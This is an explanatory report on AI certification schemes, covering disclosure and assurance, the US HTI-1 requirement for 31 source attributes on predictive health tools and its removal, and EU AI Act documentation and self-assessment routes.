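# Certifying the trustworthiness of AI systems: what a basic scheme should require developers to disclose and to prove

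## What certification is and what a certificate can say about an AI system

Certification is a written attestation by an independent body that a named system, process or organisation meets stated criteria. Electrical goods carry certificates for fire safety, companies hold them for quality control, and many engineers and actuaries hold them as individuals. AI certification is new. The first international standard for certifying how an organisation manages AI dates from late 2023, and people still disagree about what developers should have to disclose and what they should have to prove.

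A certificate is meant to help someone decide whether to rely on something. Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system deserves reliance for a stated use, while trust is people's willingness to rely on it. A label can raise trust without improving the system. A scheme should aim for warranted trust, which exists because the system is trustworthy and would fall if the system were worse.

Trustworthy AI has no generally agreed definition, as Levene of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, points out in *How ISO/IEC 42001 guides organisations toward Trustworthy AI*. Whoever designs a scheme therefore has to choose which qualities it covers. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson et al., 2024), also from NPL, sorts the usual candidates into technical qualities such as robustness and security, social qualities such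 as accountability and fairness, and qualities that span both, such as explainability and privacy.

### The parts of a scheme

A scheme for certifying an AI system starts with criteria, which the scheme's owner (a regulator, say, or a trade association) writes before anyone applies. If a firm sells software that spots other vessels in camera images for ships that steer themselves, one criterion might be that the software finds 95% of vessels within two nautical miles in daylight. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, prefer criteria like this, which set a level of performance and leave the design to the manufacturer. They also warn about criteria that don't serve the scheme's purpose. A standard meant to make coffee pots electrically safe will fail if it covers the cord but omits the heating element,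 however carefully a laboratory tests the cord.

The firm applies for the certificate and must supply evidence: test results, inspection reports, and records for an auditor to read. It matters who gathers the evidence. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, calls the supplier the first party and the buyer, or anyone acting for buyers, the second party. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product. A consultant whom the developer hires and controls still counts as first party, so an audit that a company calls "external" may be a first-party audit.

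The certification body reviews the evidence and decides whether to grant a certificate. An accreditation body in turn attests that the certification body is competent, impartial and consistent. According to Carnahan and Phelps, accreditation bodies declare their own conformity, though their peers may also assess them.

If the system passes, the firm receives a certificate whose scope is the version, use, users and conditions to which it applies. The scope would need to be set carefully for the ship software. Adel and colleagues observe that images from the Antarctic and from warm waters would differ in vessel types, light and picture quality, so a model built on one set may not work as well on the other. A certificate for use in the Mediterranean would give little reason to trust the software in Antarctic waters. According to ISO/IEC's vocabulary, a certificate is also not in itself a legal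 guarantee.

Later checks, called surveillance, follow certification. The US Federal Communications Commission, for instance, requires the bodies that certify radio transmitters to obtain samples of certified products, check them again and report every year. When a product stops meeting the criteria, the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. All this is harder with software than with radios, because a developer can change every copy overnight and, as Levene notes, a machine learning system that goes on learning may change its behaviour in use.

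Certification differs from both standards and regulation. A standard sets out agreed requirements or terms and by itself binds nobody. Certification checks something against a standard or other criteria, and is usually voluntary. A regulation is enforceable and may require outside checks, as US rules do for the testing of children's products. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, discusses both voluntary and compulsory certification for AI. A rigorous voluntary scheme could help buyers choose among products and reward trustworthy ones, whereas compulsory certification before release amounts to licensing. NTIA thought requiring certification of every AI system was impractical, and it took seriously the concern that licensing would shield large companies from new competitors.

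### Disclosure and assurance

A developer's statement that the ship software is 95% accurate is disclosure, whereas assurance requires something more, such as a laboratory measuring that accuracy on data the developer had not seen.

Disclosure is information that a developer provides in writing, whether or not anyone checks it. A developer may truthfully report 95% accuracy on an image test and still mislead readers, because the test images may resemble the training images too closely or the developer may have tried five test sets and published the best result.

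Assurance consists of evidence, and checks on that evidence, that give grounds for believing a claim. The laboratory's measurement resolves both worries, but its images still have to resemble the sea where the ship will sail, and there have to be enough of them. By the usual formula, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way on 200 images, and about one point on 2,000. Adel and colleagues insist that a measurement is incomplete without its uncertainty, but AI developers often leave it out when they claim a level of accuracy.

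Many of the items that schemes ask developers to disclose go back to two proposals from 2018. One of them, *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM, 2018), is based on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document common in telecommunications and transport in which a supplier attests that its own product meets a standard, usually after testing it itself. A FactSheet covers the intended use of an AI service, the data and methods behind its tests, the results, known risks of bias, and expected performance on unfamiliar data. Suppliers can add test results later but cannot remove old ones, and they can withhold details for competitive reasons. The IBM group saw that a supplier who chooses the metrics and test conditions may choose ones that flatter its product. They proposed precise, standard tests that customers could repeat, with third-party certification coming later and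 probably only where the stakes are highest.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a record of one or two pages to accompany a trained model. Its nine sections run from basic details to caveats. The developer names uses for which the model is unsuitable, such as analysing very short texts, and reports results separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups, because a model that does well on average can still fail badly on, say, older women with dark skin. The card should not contain trade secrets, and details of the training data may be impossible to provide, as Mitchell and colleagues accept.

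*What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 model cards and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) combined model cards with EU rules to create a reporting format for certification. The US programme for certifying health software makes a disclosure list mandatory.

Sometimes a supplier's declaration is enough. Carnahan and Phelps consider it suitable where a failure would do little harm, where suppliers face penalties for selling products that do not conform, or where someone can get such products off the market.

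### Three things to certify

Levene and Wooldridge (2023) argue in an NPL report, *Certification of Machine Learning Applications in the Context of Trustworthy AI*, that certification should cover how an organisation manages its AI, whether the system meets criteria for trustworthiness, and how its components perform in tests. A developer could do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

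ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. According to CyberSaint's *What is ISO 42001 Certification?*, it has 38 controls, which are measures that maintain or modify a risk, grouped under nine objectives. The organisation selects the controls that apply to it. An accredited body then audits it in two stages and returns for periodic surveillance, according to the certification body DQS. Among other things, the organisation should document why it is developing a system, when people will use it, and which metrics will show whether it performs as intended. The standard mentions machine learning only in its annexes, and Levene, who compares it to a tick list, finds that much of it would suit any computer system.

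Suppose the ship-software firm holds this certificate and also sells a program for screening job applicants. The auditor has established that the firm has procedures for choosing metrics, recording results and dealing with risks, but the standard sets no minimum performance for either product. The firm can show the same certificate to customers of both, even if the ship software finds 99% of vessels and the screening program rejects good candidates because of their surnames. Yacini (2026), in *ISO 42001*, writing for a company that went through the process, admits that the standard does not certify a model as accurate or unbiased. The admission is somewhat more credible because a certified company has an incentive to claim more. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* similarly distinguishes the standard, which concerns organisational practices, from the EU AI Act, which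 concerns the development and deployment of individual systems.

Certifying the system itself comes closer to telling buyers what they want to know, but it requires turning words like "fairness" into measurements. *AI Assessment in Practice*, which describes a scheme drawn from 38 source documents, reports that laws and standards give no clear instructions on which methods and metrics to use. The scheme's designers identified 95 technical methods to fill this gap.

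Component testing is the closest thing here to ordinary laboratory work. A laboratory can run the ship software on labelled images and count the misses. But a vessel also has to combine camera and radar data, plan a path and steer. Arnold and colleagues point out that a system made of safe components can still be unsafe, and that unsafe components can sometimes make a safe system.

Large language models are hard to certify this way because people use them for almost anything, so there is no single stated use to put in the scope. Adel and colleagues think it impractical for a developer to list every risk in every field. They agree that the burden of showing compliance should fall mainly on those who deploy and use the model. That makes the scope manageable, but a hospital that adapts a model may not have access to the developer's evidence.

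### The market for lemons

The economic case for certification comes from Akerlof's (1970) *The Market for "Lemons"*, which used second-hand cars to show that when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not, bad goods can drive out good ones. Autor's (2004) MIT lecture, *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, works through this with numbers that apply equally well to software.

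Suppose a good AI system is worth $2,000 to buyers and a bad one $1,000. Developers will sell a good system for no less than $1,600 and a bad one for no less than $800, so every sale could leave both sides better off. But buyers cannot tell the systems apart and will pay only the average value. If 40% are bad, the average is 0.6 × $2,000 + 0.4 × $1,000 = $1,600, which is just enough to keep the developers of good systems in the market. If half are bad, the average is $1,500, and those developers leave. Buyers can work out that only bad systems remain, and the price settles between $800 and $1,000. Good systems go unsold, although buyers value them at $400 more than their developers do.

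Disclosure alone does not help buyers identify good systems, because the developer of a bad system can also claim that its system is good. Arnold and colleagues cite Akerlof in support of FactSheets, but a FactSheet can fix the market only to the extent that buyers can check it or false entries hurt the supplier. A credible certificate lets the developer of a good system charge up to $2,000, so any fee below $400 is worth paying. It also changes how buyers judge systems without one. In Autor's version, with many grades of quality and a free, credible appraisal, each seller who reveals a good result lowers the price of goods with no revealed result, until practically all sellers have revealed theirs.

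Akerlof also lists other remedies, including guarantees and brand names. He assumes that sellers know the quality of what they are selling. That is reasonable for someone who has driven a car for years, but an AI developer may have little idea how its system will behave on unfamiliar data. In that case, an outside test informs the developer as well as the buyer.

### What the early programmes looked like

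*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) applied this reasoning to seven early programmes and proposals, using public documents and three interviews. Outsiders can establish some qualities of an AI system, such as bias, by observing it many times. Other qualities, such as how thoroughly the developer tested the system before release, can be seen only from inside the organisation, which is the best argument for auditing organisations despite the limits of ISO/IEC 42001.

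They describe two ways for certification to fail. The certificate may be false, because the system never met the criteria. Or it may be true and beside the point, because meeting the criteria does not bring about what the scheme was for, as with the coffee pot's cord. They rated four kinds of programme on both counts and on feasibility:

| What the programme certifies | Example | Feasibility | Certificate matches reality | Criteria serve the goal |
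|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems, by the developer itself | European Commission's 2020 plan for low-risk AI | High | Low | Medium |
| Systems, by a third party | Malta's government programme | Medium | High | Medium |
| Individuals | Finland's *Elements of AI* course | Medium | Low | Low |
| Organisations | A Danish label for IT security and data use | Medium | High | Medium |

The paper's ratings are judgements, and somewhat unreliable ones. For third-party certification of systems, the text gives "medium" but the table gives "high". The facts behind them are more informative. Malta's programme, launched in 2020, had accredited auditors and a compulsory activity log but had not yet received an application. More than 500,000 people had signed up for the Finnish course, but it is too introductory to count as professional training. Under the Danish plan, one organisation funded by certification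 fees would set the criteria, review the applications and carry out the audits. No programme certified the process of developing AI, a gap that ISO/IEC 42001 has since partly filled.

Cihon and colleagues found some grounds for optimism in older fields. Studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, found that certified companies tended to have the certified practices in place and that those practices were associated with better environmental performance. These are correlations, and well-run companies may be more likely to apply. Cihon and colleagues also took two competing pieces of advice from this literature. Assessors should check repeatedly and gather their own evidence, but the process should not be so onerous that good applicants stay away.

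### Shallow and deep schemes

A certification body's checks can range from reading an application to auditing the system itself. A shallow scheme has few requirements and light checks, mostly of documents, while a deep one tests the system and inspects evidence that the developer does not publish. Under some proposals, a scheme would start shallow and become deeper as certifiers gain experience.

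Autor's prices give a rough idea of how strict a scheme's checks must be at a given fee. Suppose that, in the market where half the systems are bad, every developer applies and every good system passes. A free certificate keeps good developers in the market as long as no more than two in three bad systems pass, because certified systems are then still worth at least $1,600 on average. With a fee of $200, the average has to reach $1,800, so no more than one in four bad systems can pass. A cheap scheme can therefore do some good with fairly sloppy checks, but an expensive one has to catch most bad systems to be worth its fee. However, the calculation covers only buyers and sellers. It values a bad ship detector that passes at $1,000 less than a good one, and leaves out any harm to the crew of a vessel the detector misses.

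## US health software certification: a mandatory list of disclosures about predictive tools

The United States has certified electronic health record software since 2010. Since 1 January 2025, the scheme has also required developers to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply with that software, such as a score for a patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). This requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

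The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), writes the certification criteria, and bodies it authorises certify the products. Developers take part voluntarily, but in practice they have little choice, because hospitals rely on certification to join Medicare's programmes for sharing records, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains. A briefing by the law firm Mintz, *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), put the share using certified software at more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors. These figures do not measure how many use predictive tools.

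ONC introduced the 31 disclosures in a rule called HTI-1, published in January 2024. An older criterion had covered reminders and alerts based on clinical guidelines. HTI-1 added tools whose models "derive relationships from training or example data", as the health technology association HIMSS puts it in its *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). That definition includes a sepsis score fitted to past patients' records, but not a drug interaction warning copied from a reference work. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to comply, and ONC (2023) scheduled the new criterion to replace the old one the next day.

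### What developers had to disclose

ONC's official guide to the criterion, *Decision support interventions* (2024), calls the 31 facts "source attributes" and sorts them into nine groups. For 11 of the attributes, the developer could state that the information was not available.

| Group | Attributes | What the developer had to state | Could be "not available" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer's name and contact details; who funded the work; what value the tool produces; whether that value is a prediction, a recommendation or something else | 0 |
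| Purpose | 4 | Intended use; intended patients; intended users; whether the tool informs, augments or replaces a clinician's decision | 0 |
| Cautioned uses | 2 | Tasks, situations and populations to avoid; known risks and limitations | 0 |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | Whom the data included and excluded; whether the inputs include race, language, sex and similar variables; how well the data represent those groups; how relevant the data are to the place of use | 0 |
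| Fairness process | 2 | The approach to making the output fair; ways of managing or reducing bias | 0 |
| External validation | 4 | Where the outside data came from; who ran the test; which groups the data represented; how the test worked | 4 |
| Measured performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on data from the same source as the training data; validity and fairness on data from elsewhere; studies of the effect on patients | 3 |
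| Maintenance | 4 | How, and how often, someone monitors validity and fairness; results for both on local data | 2 |
| Updating | 2 | How, and how often, the developer updates the tool; how often it corrects problems | 2 |

Validity here means how closely the tool's output matches what happens to patients. ONC set no minimum for validity or fairness and chose no metric for either. A tool that predicted barely better than chance could have a complete set of attributes and be included in certified software.

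The company that sold the record software had to fill in the attributes in plain language and keep them up to date. LexBlog says this duty applied to tools supplied "as part of certified health IT", so it covered models built by other companies, and the record company had to get the facts from the builder. If a hospital installed a model that it had developed itself or bought separately, the record software had to provide fields for the attributes, but nobody had to fill them in, so the same model could come with 31 disclosures or none depending on who supplied it.

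Only "a limited set of identified users" at the hospital could open the attributes. Patients and the public had no right to see them, and a hospital still choosing between products could see them only if the seller showed it the list. This limited how much the disclosures could help with the market for lemons, where buyers need the information before they pay.

For each predictive tool it supplied, HTI-1 also required the health-record company to analyse risks to validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy, take steps to reduce them, and have policies on how it acquired and used data. The company had to publish a summary of these practices, the only part the public could read. A developer could fill in the 31 attributes after finishing the model, whereas the risk-management requirements covered how the company worked, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does,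 though again without a minimum standard for the result.

HTI-1 was a shallow scheme that applied to nearly every American hospital. Certification bodies could confirm that the software displayed the source attributes and let users edit them, but they did not rerun the developer's tests. SLI Compliance, a firm that tests and certifies health software, told developers that ONC wanted certification bodies to pay specific attention to how products made source attributes available for review. That request covered only the shorter list under the older criterion, and it concerned access to the entries, not their accuracy.

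### Filling in the list for a readmission model

In a hypothetical example, a health records company supplies a model that estimates, at discharge, each patient's chance of an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Nurses call the patients with the highest scores. The company trained the model on records from four large teaching hospitals.

The entry for the output might read "the probability of readmission to the same hospital group within 30 days". From this, a reader can tell that a patient who falls ill again and goes to a different hospital counts in the training data as a success. "A readmission risk score" would have filled the same field but hidden this weakness. In a letter defending the disclosures, the California Department of Justice (2026) describes a widely used tool for finding patients with complex needs that actually predicted their healthcare costs. Because Black patients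 had less access to care, their costs tended to be lower, and the tool underestimated how ill they were. An entry that plainly described the output as predicted cost would have given a careful reader a chance to spot this.

The purpose entries are easy to write. The tool is for adults going home, its users are discharge nurses, and its score informs a decision. These entries reveal little by themselves, but they set the limits within which the other entries apply. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home early would be outside those limits. The way people use a prediction can cause harm even if the prediction is accurate. The California letter mentions a model at the University of California San Francisco that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could double-book them. Poorer and marginalised patients were double-booked more often.

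Under cautioned uses, a candid company would write that the model underestimates risk for people with no earlier record at the hospital, and that nobody has tried it in small rural hospitals, instead of only advising users to exercise clinical judgement. If the training data entry reads "four urban teaching hospitals, 2016 to 2019; 9% of patients preferred a language other than English", a rural hospital, or one with many Spanish speakers, can see the mismatch at once, which it couldn't do from "a large and diverse population". The two fairness-process entries are the easiest to fill without giving useful information, since a company can write a sentence about taking bias seriously in both, and even a full account of the process doesn't show whether it worked.

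A weakness is hardest to hide in the performance entries, if the company chooses its metrics honestly. Developers of clinical models usually report the AUC (area under the curve). For the readmission model, this is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who returned to hospital got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. If the model has an AUC of 0.78 on data from the four training hospitals but 0.68 at a fifth hospital, the buyer should expect something closer to 0.68, or lower.

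The nurses still can't tell from the AUC what will happen when they start making calls. Suppose the fifth hospital had 10,000 discharges, 1,500 of which led to a return, and the model flagged 2,000 patients, of whom 600 returned. The model caught 40% of the patients who returned. Of the patients it flagged, 30% returned, compared with 15% of all patients. Calls to flagged patients would therefore reach someone who returns twice as often as random calls would, but most of the patients who return would never get a call.

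The model flagged 516 of the 1,200 English speakers who returned (43%), but only 84 of the 300 speakers of other languages who returned (28%). ONC left the choice of fairness metric to the company, which could report this gap or compute a separate AUC for each group and perhaps get 0.68 and 0.67, which looks like equal treatment. Both results can be correct, because AUC measures only how well the model ranks people within each group, and the model may still rank the second group in the right order if it scores everyone in it too low.

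The company could mark external validation, external performance, and evidence that the calls reduced readmissions as not available, even though the hospital is paying for that reduction. Results on local data would also be missing at first, because the hospital has not yet used the tool. An answer of "as needed" would satisfy the requirement to disclose how often the tool is updated.

### The sepsis model

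Epic, a large American supplier of medical record software, provided hospitals with a model that gave each inpatient a sepsis score and could alert staff when the score rose too high. Epic reported an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The California letter cites their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

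Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model caught 843 cases, or a third, and missed the other 1,709. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, so about seven in eight of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Only 183 of the cases it caught involved patients who had not received timely antibiotics, and doctors and nurses were already spotting many of the others.

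Part of the gap between the two AUC figures comes from how each side calculated them. The Michigan team gave each stay a single score, the highest the model produced before sepsis began. When they instead judged individual predictions over the next 4 to 24 hours, the AUC rose to between 0.72 and 0.76, which just reaches the bottom of Epic's range. So Epic's figure could be accurate for the method it used and still mislead a hospital that wanted to know how many septic patients the alert would catch in time.

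Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. That is a fair objection to the figures for missed cases and false alarms, which depend on the threshold, but it doesn't explain the AUC, which covers every threshold. The study looked at a single health system, so the model may have done better elsewhere. In October 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model.

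The list in HTI-1 would have helped a little. Epic could have filled in the entry for performance on its own data with the range it reported. For external validation, it would have had to either report an outside test or admit there was none, and an attentive hospital might then have asked for one. But no disclosure rule could have produced the figure of 0.63, because someone had to obtain the records and run the test.

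### The penalty on candid disclosure

Developers could publish all this voluntarily, but they mostly have incentives not to. Suppose the readmission company finds that its model catches only 28% of returning patients who don't speak English, while a rival with an equally flawed model has never paid for such a test. If the company publishes the figure, a hospital comparing the two products sees a known defect in only one of them, and the rival's sales staff can quote the figure. If a patient whom the model missed dies, the family's lawyers can use the publication to show that the company knew about the flaw, whereas the rival would have no test results to hand over.

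Lying is also risky for developers. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas reached a settlement with a healthcare AI developer over what the California letter describes as false claims to providers. It is therefore safest for developers to withhold information without lying about it.

Such silence doesn't last in Autor's model, where appraisal is free. But testing a clinical model on outside data takes money and access to records, so a hospital can't tell whether a silent developer found a flaw or never tested for one. The hospital therefore has no strong reason to rate that developer lower.

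A mandate makes every company answer the same questions. A company that openly reports an unflattering result still has to show it, but its competitors must now also report a result or visibly state "not available". HTI-1 was strictest about results on the developer's own data, which every supplier had to report for both validity and fairness. It was weaker on outside tests, because a developer that had never commissioned one could truthfully leave those entries empty.

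American courts can also hold a manufacturer liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew about, so a developer who has already found a flaw may be safer disclosing it. But this liability gives developers another reason not to look for flaws.

Evidence that developers lose sales by disclosing honestly is indirect. Before HTI-1, *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (Lu et al., 2022) compared Epic's documents for 12 models with published reporting guidelines. The typical document covered about two-fifths of the applicable items. In August 2022, California's attorney general began an inquiry into hospitals' use of such tools. Many hospitals replied that they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that important information was behind "proprietary walls". Some had removed race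 from the data but reported no check on whether this reduced bias. Missing documents may also reflect haste or indifference, and neither finding shows a developer losing a sale because it was honest.

According to ONC, companies with certified products called it "unacceptable" that technology firms outside the programme could sell similar tools without making the same disclosures. Some of that objection must be about paperwork, but it also fits the idea that a company is at a disadvantage if it discloses and its competitors don't. HTI-1 removed that disadvantage among certified companies but created it for them against firms outside the programme.

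### Whether anyone read the attributes

ONC cited that complaint when it proposed to withdraw the requirement in December 2025, less than a year after it took effect. But its best argument was that nobody seemed to be using the attributes. ONC said it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one, and no published research showing that they had improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI. It added that most clinicians lack the time or technical background for such material.

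This is weaker than it sounds, because HTI-1 did not require anyone to count how often users opened the attributes, so the evidence had no obvious source, and a year is short for research on hospital purchasing. But the rule's supporters had no count either. The California Department of Justice answered that providers had told its investigators they valued understandable information from vendors. It also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The respondents were members of a coalition that promotes transparency, and people often approve of documents they never read. The letter's better evidence is that the coalition's own model cards were in use in 36 health systems.

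Some commenters on the proposal argued that the list's real readers were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams rather than clinicians at the bedside, and Nonalgorithmic makes the same argument. A committee might read the attributes once, before the hospital switches a tool on for every patient, and not need them again until something goes wrong. Counting clicks during appointments would miss this. The useful number would have been how many committees rejected a tool, restricted its use or demanded another test after reading the list, but nobody had that number when ONC had to decide whether to revise the list or drop it. Any scheme that starts with shallow requirements and plans to improve with experience needs to collect this kind of data from its first day.

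California argued for revising the card requirement, saying that ONC could improve the cards if they were hard to use or contained inadequate information. In a footnote to its letter, the state conceded that transparency has limits in an industry with so many parties, and that hospitals remain responsible for how they use certified tools.

### HTI-5 and the end of the requirement

The proposal, HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revised seven. One revision would "fully remove" what ONC by then called the AI model card requirements, according to its fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*.

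Besides citing the lack of readers and the uneven coverage, ONC argued that the benefits it had forecast for HTI-1 had not appeared and that removing the burden would promote innovation. On uneven coverage, California replied that certification influences the whole industry and that ONC should not lower its requirements to match the least regulated firms. The developers' complaint was still fair, because a hospital could buy much the same model from an uncertified firm and receive no attributes. Extending the duty to uncertified firms would also have resolved the complaint, but ONC's certification criteria apply only to companies that seek a certificate.

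California expected hospitals to adopt AI more readily if they could trust it, while ONC expected lower costs to bring in more developers. Neither supported its prediction about innovation with measurements. The cost argument is strongest for small companies, because a start-up with two customers cannot spread the work of documenting a model over hundreds of hospitals, as a large record supplier can.

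ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments had opposed removing the disclosures. ONC still deleted the source attributes for predictive tools, the risk-management duty and the obligation to keep both up to date. It did give way on much else. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ONC removed only 14 criteria, revised seven and kept 39 intact. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of record software, was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations, but did not mention model cards.

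HHS values the savings from the whole rule at $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year in perpetuity, discounted at 7%. ONC's press release *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Streamline Certification Program* put the proposal's savings at $1.53 billion. The total barely changed although HHS kept 20 criteria it had proposed to remove, so either those criteria cost developers little or HHS changed its calculation. Neither total isolates the cost of the 31 attributes, which is needed for comparison with their benefits.

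In the final rule ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. But many of the decision-support tools inside record software fall outside the FDA's device review. The discrimination rule requires hospitals, rather than developers, to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age and similar variables as inputs. Developers know what inputs their tools use, and one of the 31 attributes was a statement of those inputs. California had warned in February that hospitals would find it much harder to comply without the list.

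The final rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October and takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress from its audit office, the GAO. In early December, the 31 attributes are therefore still formally required, for about three more weeks.

After that, a hospital can get the same information only by asking for it. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the attributes into purchase contracts and asking for them again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this. A small rural hospital, whose patients are the least likely to resemble the training data, has less bargaining power. Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to keep their own records of the alerts that staff override and the outputs they reverse.

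The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, recently obtained records of that kind through a lawsuit. They come from a Medicare pilot in six states, in which AI helps to decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and human review raised this to 84%, so reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not. The difference shows roughly how much approvals depended on reviewers when the system was in use. It isn't an error rate, because the software may have passed doubtful cases to a person.

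## The EU AI Act: a legal file for high-risk systems, mostly checked by the developer

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document far more than the 31 American attributes. Their files must include test reports dated and signed by a responsible person. For most of these systems, though, the developer decides whether its own evidence is good enough. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its high-risk rules were due to start two years later. In July 2026, days before the deadline, the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

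Annex III of the Act lists eight areas where an AI system's use can make it high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside check of the product. A developer may argue that a system in an Annex III area poses no significant risk, but must document the argument and still register the system.

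### What the developer has to produce

The program for screening job applicants, from the earlier example, falls under employment. Before selling it, the developer must compile a technical file. Annex IV lists the required contents, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces it with the rest of the amended law. The file covers what the program is designed to optimise, where the training CVs came from, how people labelled them, how the developer tested the program, and how accurate it is overall and for the groups it will be used on. The developer must also explain why its performance metrics suit the system. The American list did not include this explanation, which would have helped readers judge the readmission model's fairness figures.

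The employer who buys the program, whom the Act calls the deployer, receives instructions for use. Article 13 requires these to state the program's accuracy and the metric used to measure it, the circumstances that could change that accuracy, and the risks of proper use or foreseeable misuse. They must also explain how people should oversee the program. All of this depends on the program's intended purpose, which, as defined in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes what the developer claims in its sales material. If an advert says that a program tested on warehouse staff can also select executives, the file must cover executives too.

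| Item | What it contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file (Article 11) | Design, data, tests, risks, later changes | Regulator on request; outside assessor, if there is one |
| Quality management system (Article 17) | Written procedures for design, testing, data, incidents and accountability | Regulator on request; outside assessor, if there is one |
| Monitoring after release (Articles 72 and 73) | A plan for collecting performance data; reports of serious incidents | Regulator |
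| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Purpose, accuracy, limits, risks, human oversight | Deployer; also the public, for most Annex III systems |
| Declaration of conformity (Article 47) | A signed statement that the system meets the Act | Regulator on request; also the public, for most Annex III systems |
| Registration (Article 49) | Developer, purpose, inputs, basic logic, countries of sale | The public, for most Annex III systems |

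The public can see more under the AI Act than in the United States, where only certain users at a hospital could open the attributes. A rejected applicant or a journalist will be able to look up the screening program in an EU database and read its instructions. But entries for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section, systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers, and the duty to register does not cover Annex I products. The test reports always stay with the developer, so an employer who reads "90% accurate" can't check them to verify the figure.

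The Act also doesn't specify whether 90% accuracy is enough. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level and sets no number, which is understandable because the law covers uses as different as lifts and loan applications.

Few developers write this much voluntarily. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than four million documentation cards on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, along with users' discussions and developers' notes on changes. Only about 1,500 records mentioned the Act, and statements about compliance tended to cover who was responsible for it rather than how it was achieved. They also cite an earlier check of 100 model cards against Annex IV, which found technical details usually present but safety information largely missing. These gaps broke no law, because the Annex IV rules were not yet in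 force, but they give some idea of how much new work the file will involve.

The July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, lightens that work a little. The original Act let small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for the technical file, which outside assessors must accept. The amendment extends this option to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps. It also requires the Commission, the EU's executive, to publish guidance with a voluntary template for the monitoring plan, rather than impose a binding one. The guidance is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first developers need a plan.

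### Who checks the file

The developer of the applicant-screening program checks compliance itself, under a procedure called internal control. It confirms that its quality management system meets Article 17, compares the technical file with the Act's requirements, and verifies that it designed the system and planned its monitoring as the file describes. It then signs the declaration, attaches the CE mark, and registers the program. No outsider has to read the file before the first sale. This self-declaration is the normal route for seven of the eight areas in Annex III.

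The other route uses a notified body, a certification body that a national authority has designated and reported to the Commission. The notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical file. It can inspect the training and test data, demand more evidence, and run its own tests if the developer's don't satisfy it. If these checks are not enough, it can ask for access to the trained model. It also returns for periodic audits. The scheme is thorough, and it could have caught the problem with the American sepsis model.

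Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can need assessment by a notified body. These systems identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by their physical features, or infer their emotions. The developer may still choose internal control if it has applied official standards that cover the requirements. It must use a notified body if such standards don't exist or if it has applied only part of them. When the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public regulator acts as the notified body.

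Annex I products follow the procedure in their own product law, with the AI requirements added. Some of those laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows official standards. The amendment keeps that option only for manufacturers that also apply standards or Commission specifications covering all the AI requirements.

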